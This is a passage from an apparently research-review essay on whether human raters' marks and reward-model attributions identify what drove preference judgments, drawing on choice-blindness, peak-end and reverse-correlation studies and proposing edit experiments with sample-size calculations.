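A robot hitting a chair meets both conditions and a slight lurch may meet neither, so raters may mark the collision even when it was the lurch that put them off. To test how much raters know, other people could guess the marks from the two videos and the rater's choice. If their guesses identify what changed the judgment as well as the rater's own marks do, the marks add nothing an outsider couldn't infer. Some influences also have no moment to mark, such as a rater's preference for whichever video is on the right.

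Critics objected that some of the experiments behind this view used unsuitable statistical tests, and a reanalysis of one found clear evidence that people did have access to their reasons. The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon made the best-known defense of verbal reports. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* treats their dispute with Nisbett and Wilson as typical of the polarized debate over introspection, and quotes Ericsson and Simon's 1984 description of verbal reports as "a rich source of data" that researchers can combine with other data. Ericsson and Simon trusted these reports most when people said what they were thinking during a task, and less when people explained afterwards why they did something.

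The two sides disagree less than this suggests, since Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that some reports are accurate. For raters, the useful question is which conditions make a mark trustworthy. One condition may be when the rater makes it.

### Justifying a choice one did not make

Wu tested raters with a method from research on choice blindness. An experimenter secretly switches a person's choice, then asks the person to explain it. In the original experiments, people chose between faces and noticed only 13 percent of the switches at the time. When researchers reversed people's answers to moral and political questions, people noticed between a third and a half of the reversals.

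Wu recruited 50 people online. Each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and, for ten of the pairs, wrote down why the response they chose was better. In four of those ten cases, the page that asked for reasons showed only the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants pointed out the switch in only 18 of 200 cases (9 percent).

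One participant had chosen a reasonable explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed the other response, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". But many participants did not adapt their reasons in this way. Language models sorted all 200 justifications by the response they matched, with a manual check of every case:

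| Justification | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Points out that this was not the chosen response | 18 | 9% |
| Matches the response the participant had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matches the switched response | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

The 91 percent figure therefore overstates how often people made up their reasons. Among the 111 undetected cases with enough detail to classify, 62 percent of the justifications matched the response the participant had actually chosen. These participants seem to have written down something they remembered about that response, whether or not they noticed that the page showed a different one. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the switch in a questionnaire afterwards, so some of those who said nothing had noticed it.

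Even so, 42 justifications praised features of a response the participant had just rejected, so those features can't explain the choice. The undetected justifications were also similar to genuine ones in length and writing time, so a developer couldn't have used either to filter them out. A justification that matches the real choice isn't necessarily correct either, because the participant may have remembered a detail that didn't influence it.

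The same thing could happen with marks made after a judgment. Suppose a rater chooses segment B, and the marking page wrongly presents segment A as the choice. The rater might mark the arrival at the door as the deciding moment. That mark would look as sensible as any other, but it wouldn't explain the rater's choice. Wu's experiment shows that people can give a convincing reason that played no part in their choice, so a mark can't be trusted just because it makes sense. The experiment doesn't show that raters usually invent their marks, because real annotation tools don't switch choices. Keeping both segments on the screen, as professional tools often do, might make mistakes easier to catch.

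Wu did not test marks that people make while they are still watching. A rater who presses a key as the robot clips the chair can still see the event and has no decision to justify yet. But raters can still be influenced by something they don't notice, and looking for moments to mark may change how they judge the video. Their view of a moment may also change as they watch. A bump that seemed decisive at step 2 may not matter to the rater once the robot has delivered the parcel.

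The experiment also doesn't show that the choices were unreliable. Participants chose before the switch, so the labels would have recorded their real choices, though those choices may not have been stable.

Using language models as raters doesn't avoid these problems. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected this, but some models relied on the reasons they had written earlier in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 1.5 percent of the time when its earlier reasons were available and 51.7 percent when it had given only a choice.

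### Ratings without a stable preference

Asking what moved a rater assumes that the rater had a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this assumption is often doubtful. They draw on survey research from the 1960s onwards, in which people who were asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to have answered to be polite or to avoid looking ignorant.

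The researchers looked for the same pattern in PRISM, where raters score responses on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which a rater had scored an identical response to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning there was nothing to have a preference about, and another 14 as preferences the rater had constructed on the spot. For example, one rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps seeing it as balanced one time and evasive the other. Because the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

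A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of how common inconsistency is. Its raters scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and some scored pairs of prompts that meant the same thing in different words. The two scores were within 15 points in 70.8 percent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7 percent. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to one wording of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the other.

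These inconsistencies did not cancel out. Raters whose inconsistency was below the median gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the others. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 percent of prompts.

This effect is large, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts are better, because removing raters at random would also change some close majorities. Part of the 13-point difference may come from the scale, since a person who scores nearly everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. They also accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and the same is likely true of many robot videos.

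If a rater would have given a different answer on another occasion for no particular reason, there may be no critical event to find. The rater can still mark one if asked, and an attribution method will still divide up the score. In an extreme example from Wu's experiments, a reward model was trained on HH-RLHF with half the labels reversed at random, which left no information about preferences in them. The model still tended to rank responses by length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Even an accurate attribution for that model would reveal nothing about the raters.

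Less extreme damage to the labels is hard to detect. Reversing 10 percent of them lowered accuracy on new pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing 30 percent did far more harm when Wu chose the pairs that were hardest for a model to separate than with the easiest ones. Raters are probably also least consistent on close pairs, so their errors may be concentrated where they do the most harm.

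An easy check is to show raters a few pairs twice. If a rater's choice changes, there is little point in analyzing the mark that came with it. If the choice and the mark both stay the same, the rater is at least consistent, but someone who always assumes that collisions matter will mark them every time, whether or not they affected the choice.

Repeated pairs can't detect raters who consistently interpret the question in different ways. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting, and their marks might reveal the difference.

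### How much people can put into words

A stable preference can still be hard to explain. Spangher and colleagues, who compared programs, written criteria and a directly trained model, offer the broadest estimate of how much of people's preferences can be stated. They measure how well each method predicts people's judgments on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, then calculate:

articulable share = (score with programs and written criteria − 0.5) / (score of the full model − 0.5)

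For votes on short stories in a Reddit writing forum, the scores were 0.665 and 0.792. Subtracting 0.5 from each gives a share of 0.165 / 0.292, or 57 percent. The share was about 85 percent for votes on jokes, which surprised the researchers. Experts' selections were the easiest to capture in words, and community votes were the hardest. For academic papers, the share was 64 percent for prizes, 61 percent for acceptance and 58 percent for citations. The unexplained part tended to be larger when more people contributed to each judgment.

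This last result makes the estimates hard to apply to an individual rater. A story's votes combine the tastes of many readers, and each reader might be able to explain their own vote even if no list of criteria captures the total. The calculation also excludes personal taste, which the researchers group with noise, but personal taste may be what a developer wants to learn from one rater's marks.

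The study also contains evidence that people can recognize features the written criteria missed. Two annotators read 50 texts per task that the full model scored high and the criteria scored low, and described what the texts had in common. For 62 percent of the texts, they pointed to something in the text, most often clear writing or a twist, such as a surprise ending. They could identify these qualities but often found it hard to describe them further.

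That is encouraging for marks, because a reader who can't define a good twist can still highlight the sentence where it happens. Clear writing is harder to mark because it is spread over the whole text. And the annotators were describing what a group of texts had in common, not what caused their own choices, so they may have been making the kind of plausible inference that Nisbett and Wilson describe.

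### Where raters look and what they click

Eye tracking and interface records seem to avoid these difficulties because they capture what people do while they judge, without requiring them to explain anything.

*OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 people who read pairs of AI responses and chose between them. They spent slightly longer per word on responses labeled "rejected" in the dataset, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Those labels didn't come from the participants, some of whom may have preferred the rejected responses. People can also look at a word longer for many reasons, such as confusion, disagreement or a misspelling.

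The researchers then compared reading times with the attention weights of about 17 language models and reward models. Training on human preferences did not consistently bring the weights closer to human reading, though one might expect it to if the weights showed what raters care about. The basic version of Llama 3.1 generally matched human reading better than a reward model built on it. The matches may also partly reflect word length, because people look longer at long words, and language models often split long words into several tokens, whose attention the researchers added together. A correlation between reading times and attention weights is therefore weak evidence that either records what moved the rater.

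Gaze is more informative about which option a person will choose. In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026), 30 people each compared 60 pairs of AI-generated images. They divided their gaze evenly at first, but in the last second or so it shifted toward the image they were about to choose. When they pressed the key, they were looking at that image about 80 percent of the time. The last place they looked predicted their choice with 76 percent accuracy, and the other gaze measurements reached 68 percent without it.

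People looked at the image they chose for an average of 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13. In the text study, people spent more time per word on the rejected responses. These measures aren't directly comparable, but they show that people can spend longer on either the option they choose or the one they reject. People may look longer at an image because they already prefer it, although earlier research suggests that looking can also strengthen a preference. Papadopoulos and colleagues analyzed each image as a whole, so their results can't show whether a distorted hand or a beautiful sky determined the choice.

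The measure of confidence may be more useful in practice. People switched between the images 0.38 times per second when their confidence was low and 0.31 times when it was high. The number of switches identified high-confidence choices with 66 percent accuracy, compared with 55 percent for always guessing the more common answer. A developer could use the number of switches to find doubtful choices and show those pairs again before asking what mattered.

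For a robot video, eye movements are probably better at ruling moments out than at showing which ones mattered. An event that a rater never looked near probably didn't affect the choice, though a loud scrape can influence someone who is looking elsewhere. But raters can also look at events that don't affect their choice. Everyone watching segment A may look at the chair as the robot approaches, including a rater who doesn't mind the bump and objects only to the lurch.

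He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaJudge*, compared interface records directly with people's own accounts. Thirty-two trained annotators made 4,200 judgments about AI responses while the software logged what they opened and when. They then watched replays of their sessions and explained their reasoning aloud. The researchers gave language models a few examples of one annotator's past judgments, with or without this extra material, and had them predict the same person's judgments on new pairs. Annotators could prefer either response or neither, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The table gives average accuracy:

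| Material in the examples | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments only | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgments and interface records | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Judgments and spoken explanations | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| All three | 46.9% | 51.0% |

The explanations improved the predictions, so they probably weren't pure invention. But they could be useful without accurately reporting what caused each choice. A person who believes "I dislike long answers" may apply that belief in future judgments even if something else decided the last one. The researchers acknowledge that the explanations may partly rationalize the original decisions. The gains were also small, and on average the system did not reliably beat the simple rule of always predicting each person's most frequent answer.

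The interface records made predictions worse, perhaps because the language models received them as detailed lists of events. Summaries, such as how often someone reread a response, might work better. Explanations took about five times as long to collect per item, so a developer would probably want them only for a sample of judgments.

### Marks on the cause of a failure

None of these studies can show whether a particular mark is right, because nobody knows independently what moved the rater. Researchers have come closer to an independent check for marks of where an agent's run went wrong.

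Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted coding agents from successive points in their own failed runs. If hₜ is everything that has happened up to step t, its value V(hₜ) is the probability that the agent succeeds when it continues from there with its remaining steps. The cost of step t is the drop in that probability:

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

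Suppose the robot in segment B has an 80 percent chance of reaching the door when it starts, and chooses a long route at step 2:

| Step | Chance of arriving after the step | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1: sets off | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2: takes the long route | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3: keeps going | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4: stops short | 0 | 0.1 |

The drops add up to the robot's initial chance of success, and step 2 accounts for three quarters of it. Someone watching the video would be more likely to mark step 4, where the failure becomes visible.

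Shen and colleagues measured these probabilities for 47 failed runs of their main agent, using an average of 331 restarts per run. They also had four language models mark the first mistake in each run. Of the 162 marks, 81 percent came after the largest drop or at a step where the measured probability did not fall. Only seven were at the step with the largest drop. A person with a background in software engineering reviewed 30 of the same runs and found no mistake in seven. Of this person's 23 marks, 83 percent were late or at a step with no measured drop.

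The result for people therefore depends on one annotator. The researchers often used only 16 restarts before and after a mark, too few to detect a small change, so some of the steps with no measured drop may have done a little harm. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually, so there was no good way to follow the instruction to mark one mistake. In simulations of the measurement procedure, it found the exact step with the largest drop only 28 percent of the time, even with the full set of restarts.

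The marks were still a poor guide to when the agent should restart. The researchers estimated that restarting at points chosen from the measured probabilities would have raised the success rate on the affected tasks from 44 to 57 percent. Restarting at the models' marks would have lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because some of the models also found mistakes in successful runs.

These figures don't measure how well raters know their own concerns. In segment B, step 4 is the wrong answer to "what made the robot fail?" but may be the right answer to "what did you dislike?" An annotator looking for the cause of a failure also has to guess what the agent would have done otherwise, whereas a rater reports their own judgment. The equivalent test for raters would be to show people altered segments with the collision removed and measure how much the chance of choosing segment A changes.

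## Testing both methods on the raters themselves

If the collision turned raters against segment A, fewer should reject it when the robot doesn't hit the chair. To test this, a researcher can show one group the original pair of segments, show another group the same pair with the collision edited out, and ask both groups which segment they prefer. Suppose 70 percent choose segment B when segment A contains the collision, and 60 percent do when it doesn't. The collision then lowered the share of raters who chose segment A by ten percentage points.

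Random assignment to the two groups makes the edit the only systematic difference between them. The result doesn't depend on the reward model or on anyone's ability to explain a choice, so it can be evidence against an attribution, a mark or both.

The test measures an effect on a group, though. A ten-point shift could mean that the collision changed the choice of one rater in ten, or that it made every rater slightly less likely to choose segment A. A rater can't see the same pair for the first time twice, so a researcher can't directly check whether that rater would have chosen differently without the collision.

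### Changing how an experience ends

Psychologists have long run experiments like this on people's judgments of their own experiences. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 students hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. The extra 30 seconds still hurt, but less. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, even though it involved more pain in total.

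The new ending seems to be why students preferred the longer trial. For 21 students, discomfort fell by at least two points on a 0-to-14 scale during the last 30 seconds, and 17 of them chose the longer trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief and split almost evenly between the two trials. In a second experiment, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial.

The students' own accounts would not have revealed this. They tended to say, wrongly, that the longer trial was less cold at its worst, and none mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile.

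Kahneman and colleagues explain the result with what became known as the peak-end rule. People judge an unpleasant episode by something like the average of its worst moment and its last, and mostly ignore how long it lasted. They also describe an earlier experiment that is closer to what raters do, because participants judged someone else's experience from a list of discomfort ratings. The ratings ran from 0 to 10 and were supposedly made every five minutes. Participants judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, even though the first adds five minutes of discomfort. The average of peak and end is 6 for the first series and 8 for the second. Across all series, peak and end together accounted for 94 percent of the variation in judgments, and duration added only 3 percent.

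In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed different people different versions of the same film clips, as an edit test would. They made short versions of 12 clips without a plot, such as penguins diving off a glacier. Each of 32 students saw half of the clips in the short version and the other half in a version about three times as long. The students rated the long versions of the pleasant clips 52.9 out of 100 on average and the short versions 49.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

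The largest of these experiments, *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003), randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one with a gentler ending, in which the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Staff opened the envelope with the assignment only in the final stage, so they couldn't treat patients differently before then. Patients who had the gentler ending rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.9 for the others, and 8.3 percent of them ranked the procedure as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences, compared with 14.0 percent of the others.

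The effect on what patients did next is less certain. Over about five years, 53 percent of those with the gentler ending came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48 percent of the others. The difference was distinguishable from chance only after the researchers adjusted for medical history and findings. They had designed the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent change in return rates, so 682 people were too few to establish a smaller one.

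### How far the peak-end rule holds

These experiments are good evidence that changing one part of an experience can change how people judge it, but weaker evidence that people generally judge by the peak and the end. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found a strong correlation, 0.58, between peak-end scores and people's overall evaluations. But the average of all the moments correlated with those evaluations about as strongly.

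Correlations can't establish which moments raters care about. Yashiro and Motoyoshi (2020) point out in *Peak-at-end rule* that an experience with a high peak usually has a high average too. In the colonoscopy trial, patients' later ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with their average pain, 0.44 with their worst pain and only 0.33 with their pain at the end. We know the ending mattered because the researchers changed it, but someone with only these figures might have dismissed it. The same problem arises when a reward model learns from labels on behavior that nobody varied deliberately.

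Which moments matter also depends on when people give their judgment. Sinclair, Wang and Adcock (2024), in *First impressions or good endings?*, ran nine studies in which 569 people opened boxes of objects. The objects varied in value, but every box had the same total value. Shortly afterwards, people strongly preferred boxes with the most valuable objects at the beginning. People who gave their first judgment after a night's delay liked a cluster of valuable objects equally well at the beginning, middle or end. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) describes research on ordinary days in three national samples, which found that people's ratings of a whole day depended little on how it ended. The best predictor was the average of their feelings, weighted by how long each lasted.

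Kim and colleagues cite Kahneman's work to support letting a reward model weight some moments more than others. This is reasonable, but his work doesn't show which moments raters weight most when they judge a three-second robot clip immediately after watching it. Researchers need to experiment on clips like these to find out.

### Estimating a weight for every moment

An edit test requires a guess about which event to change. Perception researchers avoid that guess with a method called reverse correlation. They make small random changes to every moment over many trials, then work out which changes went with which answers.

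*An initial 'snapshot' of sensory information biases the likelihood and speed* explains the logic for an experiment with two flickering squares. The random flickers cancel out when averaged over all trials, but when a researcher averages only the trials with the same answer, they no longer cancel at the moments that influenced that answer.

Yashiro and Motoyoshi used a version based on regression. Ten observers, one of them an author, saw eight striped patterns in a row and said whether the average tilt was clockwise or counterclockwise. The probability of answering "clockwise" is modeled in much the same way as a choice in the Bradley-Terry formula:

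P(clockwise) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₈x₈)))

Here xₜ is the tilt of pattern t, wₜ is its weight, and b accounts for any general bias toward one answer. Fitting the formula to an observer's answers gives an estimate of each weight. The computer draws each tilt separately, so one pattern's tilt doesn't predict another's, whereas in ordinary robot videos the lurch consistently accompanies the collision.

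Although the task was to judge the average, later patterns counted for more. In the model that the researchers fitted to the results, each pattern counted about 0.75 times as much as the next one, which gives these weights relative to the last:

| Pattern | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 1 |

Observers also gave unusually large tilts less influence than expected early in the sequence and more near the end. To show this, Yashiro and Motoyoshi had to compare people with a simulated observer that weighted all the patterns equally. Even the simulated observer's answers matched the direction of large tilts more often than that of small ones, because large tilts move the average more. Similarly, a violent collision could correlate strongly with raters' choices even if raters paid it no special attention.

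Judgments of loudness show the opposite pattern. *Temporal loudness weights* (Fischenich, Hots and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which the start of a sound counted four to five times as much as later parts. In the paper's first experiment, which had half-second silences between the parts, the weights did not reliably differ. So weights measured in one task are a poor guide to the weights in another.

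With robots, a simulator could randomly add or leave out a bump, a wobble or a pause at each step, and raters could compare each clip with a standard one. Fischenich and colleagues use a rule of thumb of 100 trials per part, so a clip with four steps would need 400 judgments. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per judgment, and at that rate one rater could make all 400 in about half an hour. A clip with 100 steps would need 10,000 judgments, so researchers would have to group the steps into longer stretches.

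Unlike a single edit, the method can estimate weights for one person, because the clips keep changing and the rater never has to judge the same one afresh. Researchers could then train a reward model on the same rater's choices and check whether a bump at step 2 changes the model's prediction as much as it changes the rater's answers, a comparison missing from Kim and colleagues' figure.

The formula adds up separate effects, so it would miss a bump that bothers the rater only when a lurch follows, unless the researchers add a term for the combination. Researchers also debate what the weights mean. *Psychophysical reverse correlation reflects both sensory and decision-making processes* shows that these weights can differ from the weight that the senses give to each moment, for instance because the delay between seeing and responding varies. This matters less for a study of raters, where the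 aim is to learn what changed the choice, whether it affected what the rater saw or how the rater decided.

### Keeping the question the same

Raters' choices also depend on how researchers ask for them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues deliberately changed people's choices without changing what they had learned about the value of each outcome. Participants compared pairs of routes in a task much like the earlier delivery-van experiment on regret. They lost one point for each move, gained one for a coin and gained 50 for reaching the destination.

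The researchers tried to make these choices follow one of two rules, summed reward or regret. They displayed each path's total or regret on the screen, trained people to calculate it, or reworded the question. Instead of the neutral "Which path do you prefer?", they asked which path had better immediate outcomes, to encourage summed reward, or which reflected better decision-making, to encourage regret.

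| What changed | People per group | Shift toward summed reward | Shift toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
| Training on the same task | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Training on a different task | 10 | Clear | None |
| Wording of the question | 9 | Small | Too small to be sure |

Displaying numbers on the screen was enough to make participants use them, even though nobody had told them to. The effects of wording were harder to predict. In a version of the task with random teleportation, the researchers meant the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people judge by the expected outcome, but its only clear effect was to move their choices toward regret.

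A comparison of marks and edits could easily go wrong for this reason. A rater asked which robot had the better outcome may choose segment A because the robot arrived, and mark the arrival. The same rater may reject segment A when asked which robot made better decisions, because the robot set off too fast. If the marks came from people who answered the first question and the edit test used the second, an accurate mark would look wrong.

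The instructions, training, screen, question and stated purpose therefore have to be the same for everyone. The stated purpose matters because people in experiments cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system. The format of the information can matter too. *Duration neglect by numbers* (Liersch and McKenzie, 2009) found that people neglect how long an episode lasted when they see it as numbers, but not when they see it as a graph.

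To check whether marking itself affects the choices, researchers can have some raters choose without marking and compare the two groups.

### Comparing attributions with marks

Movva and colleagues compared features from preference data with raters' written explanations, and Michaud and colleagues compared saliency maps with edits that a reward model scored. A direct comparison of attributions and marks would test both against the choices of people who saw the edited behavior. It could run as follows:

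1. Draw pairs of segments at random from behavior that the reward model did not train on.
2. Ask a first group of raters to choose a segment from each pair and then mark the moment that mattered most. Take the most common mark.
3. Apply the attribution method to a reward model that learned from choices alone, and take its top moment.
4. Pick another noticeable moment at random as a control.
5. Make a separate edited version for each of the three moments, changing as little else as possible. People who don't know which method picked the moment should check that the result looks natural.
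6. Show the original and the edited versions to new raters, assigned at random, with each person seeing only one version of a pair.
7. Compare how far each edit shifts the choices.

The comparison also needs an edit that should change nothing, such as a different carpet, and a planted event that almost everyone should dislike. Suppose the attribution picks the collision, most raters mark the lurch, and the results for the corridor are these:

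| Version of segment A | Reason for the edit | Share choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 70% |
| No contact, same lurch | Top attribution | 69% |
| Contact, smooth recovery | Most common mark | 60% |
| Slower start, same collision and lurch | Random moment | 70% |
| Different carpet | Should change nothing | 70% |
| Robot also drops the parcel | Planted event | 90% |

In this case the marks correctly identified what mattered to the raters and the attribution did not, even if it was faithful to the reward model. If removing the contact had lowered the share to 60 percent and smoothing the recovery had left it at 70, the attribution would have been the better guide. If changing the random moment had lowered the share by a similar amount, neither method would have done better than picking any noticeable event.

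The last two rows show whether the experiment works. If the new carpet also lowered the share to 60 percent, something about the editing would be influencing the raters, and the result for the lurch would mean little. If dropping the parcel made no difference, the raters probably weren't paying attention.

Planted events also allow a harder test of both methods, because the researchers know what they added. Following the cold-water experiment, they could add two seconds of smooth driving to the end of segment A and see whether more people choose it. If more people do, but hardly anyone marks the new ending, then marks miss an influence that the experiment can detect. For a fair test of attributions, the reward model's training data would need to include clips with such endings and raters' choices about them.

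Both methods will often pick the same moment. Those pairs can show whether the shared answer is right but not which method is better, so researchers should report how often the methods agree and analyze the remaining pairs separately.

Group results can also hide differences between raters. If smoothing out the lurch makes some people like the clip more and others like it less, the overall result may not change. One remedy is to sort the new raters by what they mark in other clips. If marks reflect people's own concerns, smoothing out the lurch should have a larger effect on people who usually mark lurches than on people who usually mark collisions.

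### How many judgments it takes

The standard formula for comparing two percentages, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of judgments for each version:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 sets the significance level, a 5 percent chance of reporting a shift when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real shift of this size. For a fall from 70 to 60 percent:

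n = (1.322 + 0.564)² / 0.1² ≈ 356

The total depends on how many versions need judging:

| Plan | Versions | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| One event | 2 | 712 |
| Ten events in one pair, with a shared original | 11 | 3,916 |
| Ten events in ten different pairs | 20 | 7,120 |
| Ten pairs, each with all six versions in the corridor table | 60 | 21,360 |

The largest plan would take 71 hours of judging if raters spent about 12 seconds per pair, as they did with the plain interface in Lyu and colleagues' study. A company that already collects labels could afford that. Making 50 clean edits may well be harder than the judging.

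Testing ten events separately also increases the risk of a false alarm. If none of them mattered, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one appeared to matter. Dividing the significance level by ten keeps the overall risk near 5 percent, but raises the number of judgments needed per version from 356 to 605.

Smaller differences take many more judgments to detect, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. If removing the marked event lowers the share choosing B to 60 percent and removing the attributed event lowers it to 65, telling the two results apart takes 1,471 judgments per version. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) makes a similar calculation for comparisons of language models. When people prefer one model's responses 56 percent of the time, it takes about 731 judgments to have a 90 percent chance of detecting that the figure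 isn't 50. Lee warns that when a study finds no difference, it was often too small to detect one, and the same applies to an edit that seems to have no effect.

To compare the methods in general, it makes more sense to spread the judgments over a few hundred pairs and average the shifts than to measure ten events precisely, because ten pairs from one corridor might all happen to favor marks. Similar clips would make a shift easier to detect by reducing the variation from the material, but the conclusion would apply to fewer situations.

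All these figures assume that the judgments are independent. If 36 raters each judged the same version ten times and always repeated themselves, there would be 360 answers but only 36 opinions. A common correction multiplies the required number by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of judgments from each rater and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten judgments each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so 356 judgments become 997, from about 100 raters. The small groups in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' wording experiment raise this concern, because the statistical tests compared individual choices and each of the nine people in a group made many.

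Showing each rater both the original and the edited version could reduce the number needed, because differences between raters would largely cancel out. But a rater who sees the same corridor twice, once with the collision and once without, will probably guess what the researchers are testing.
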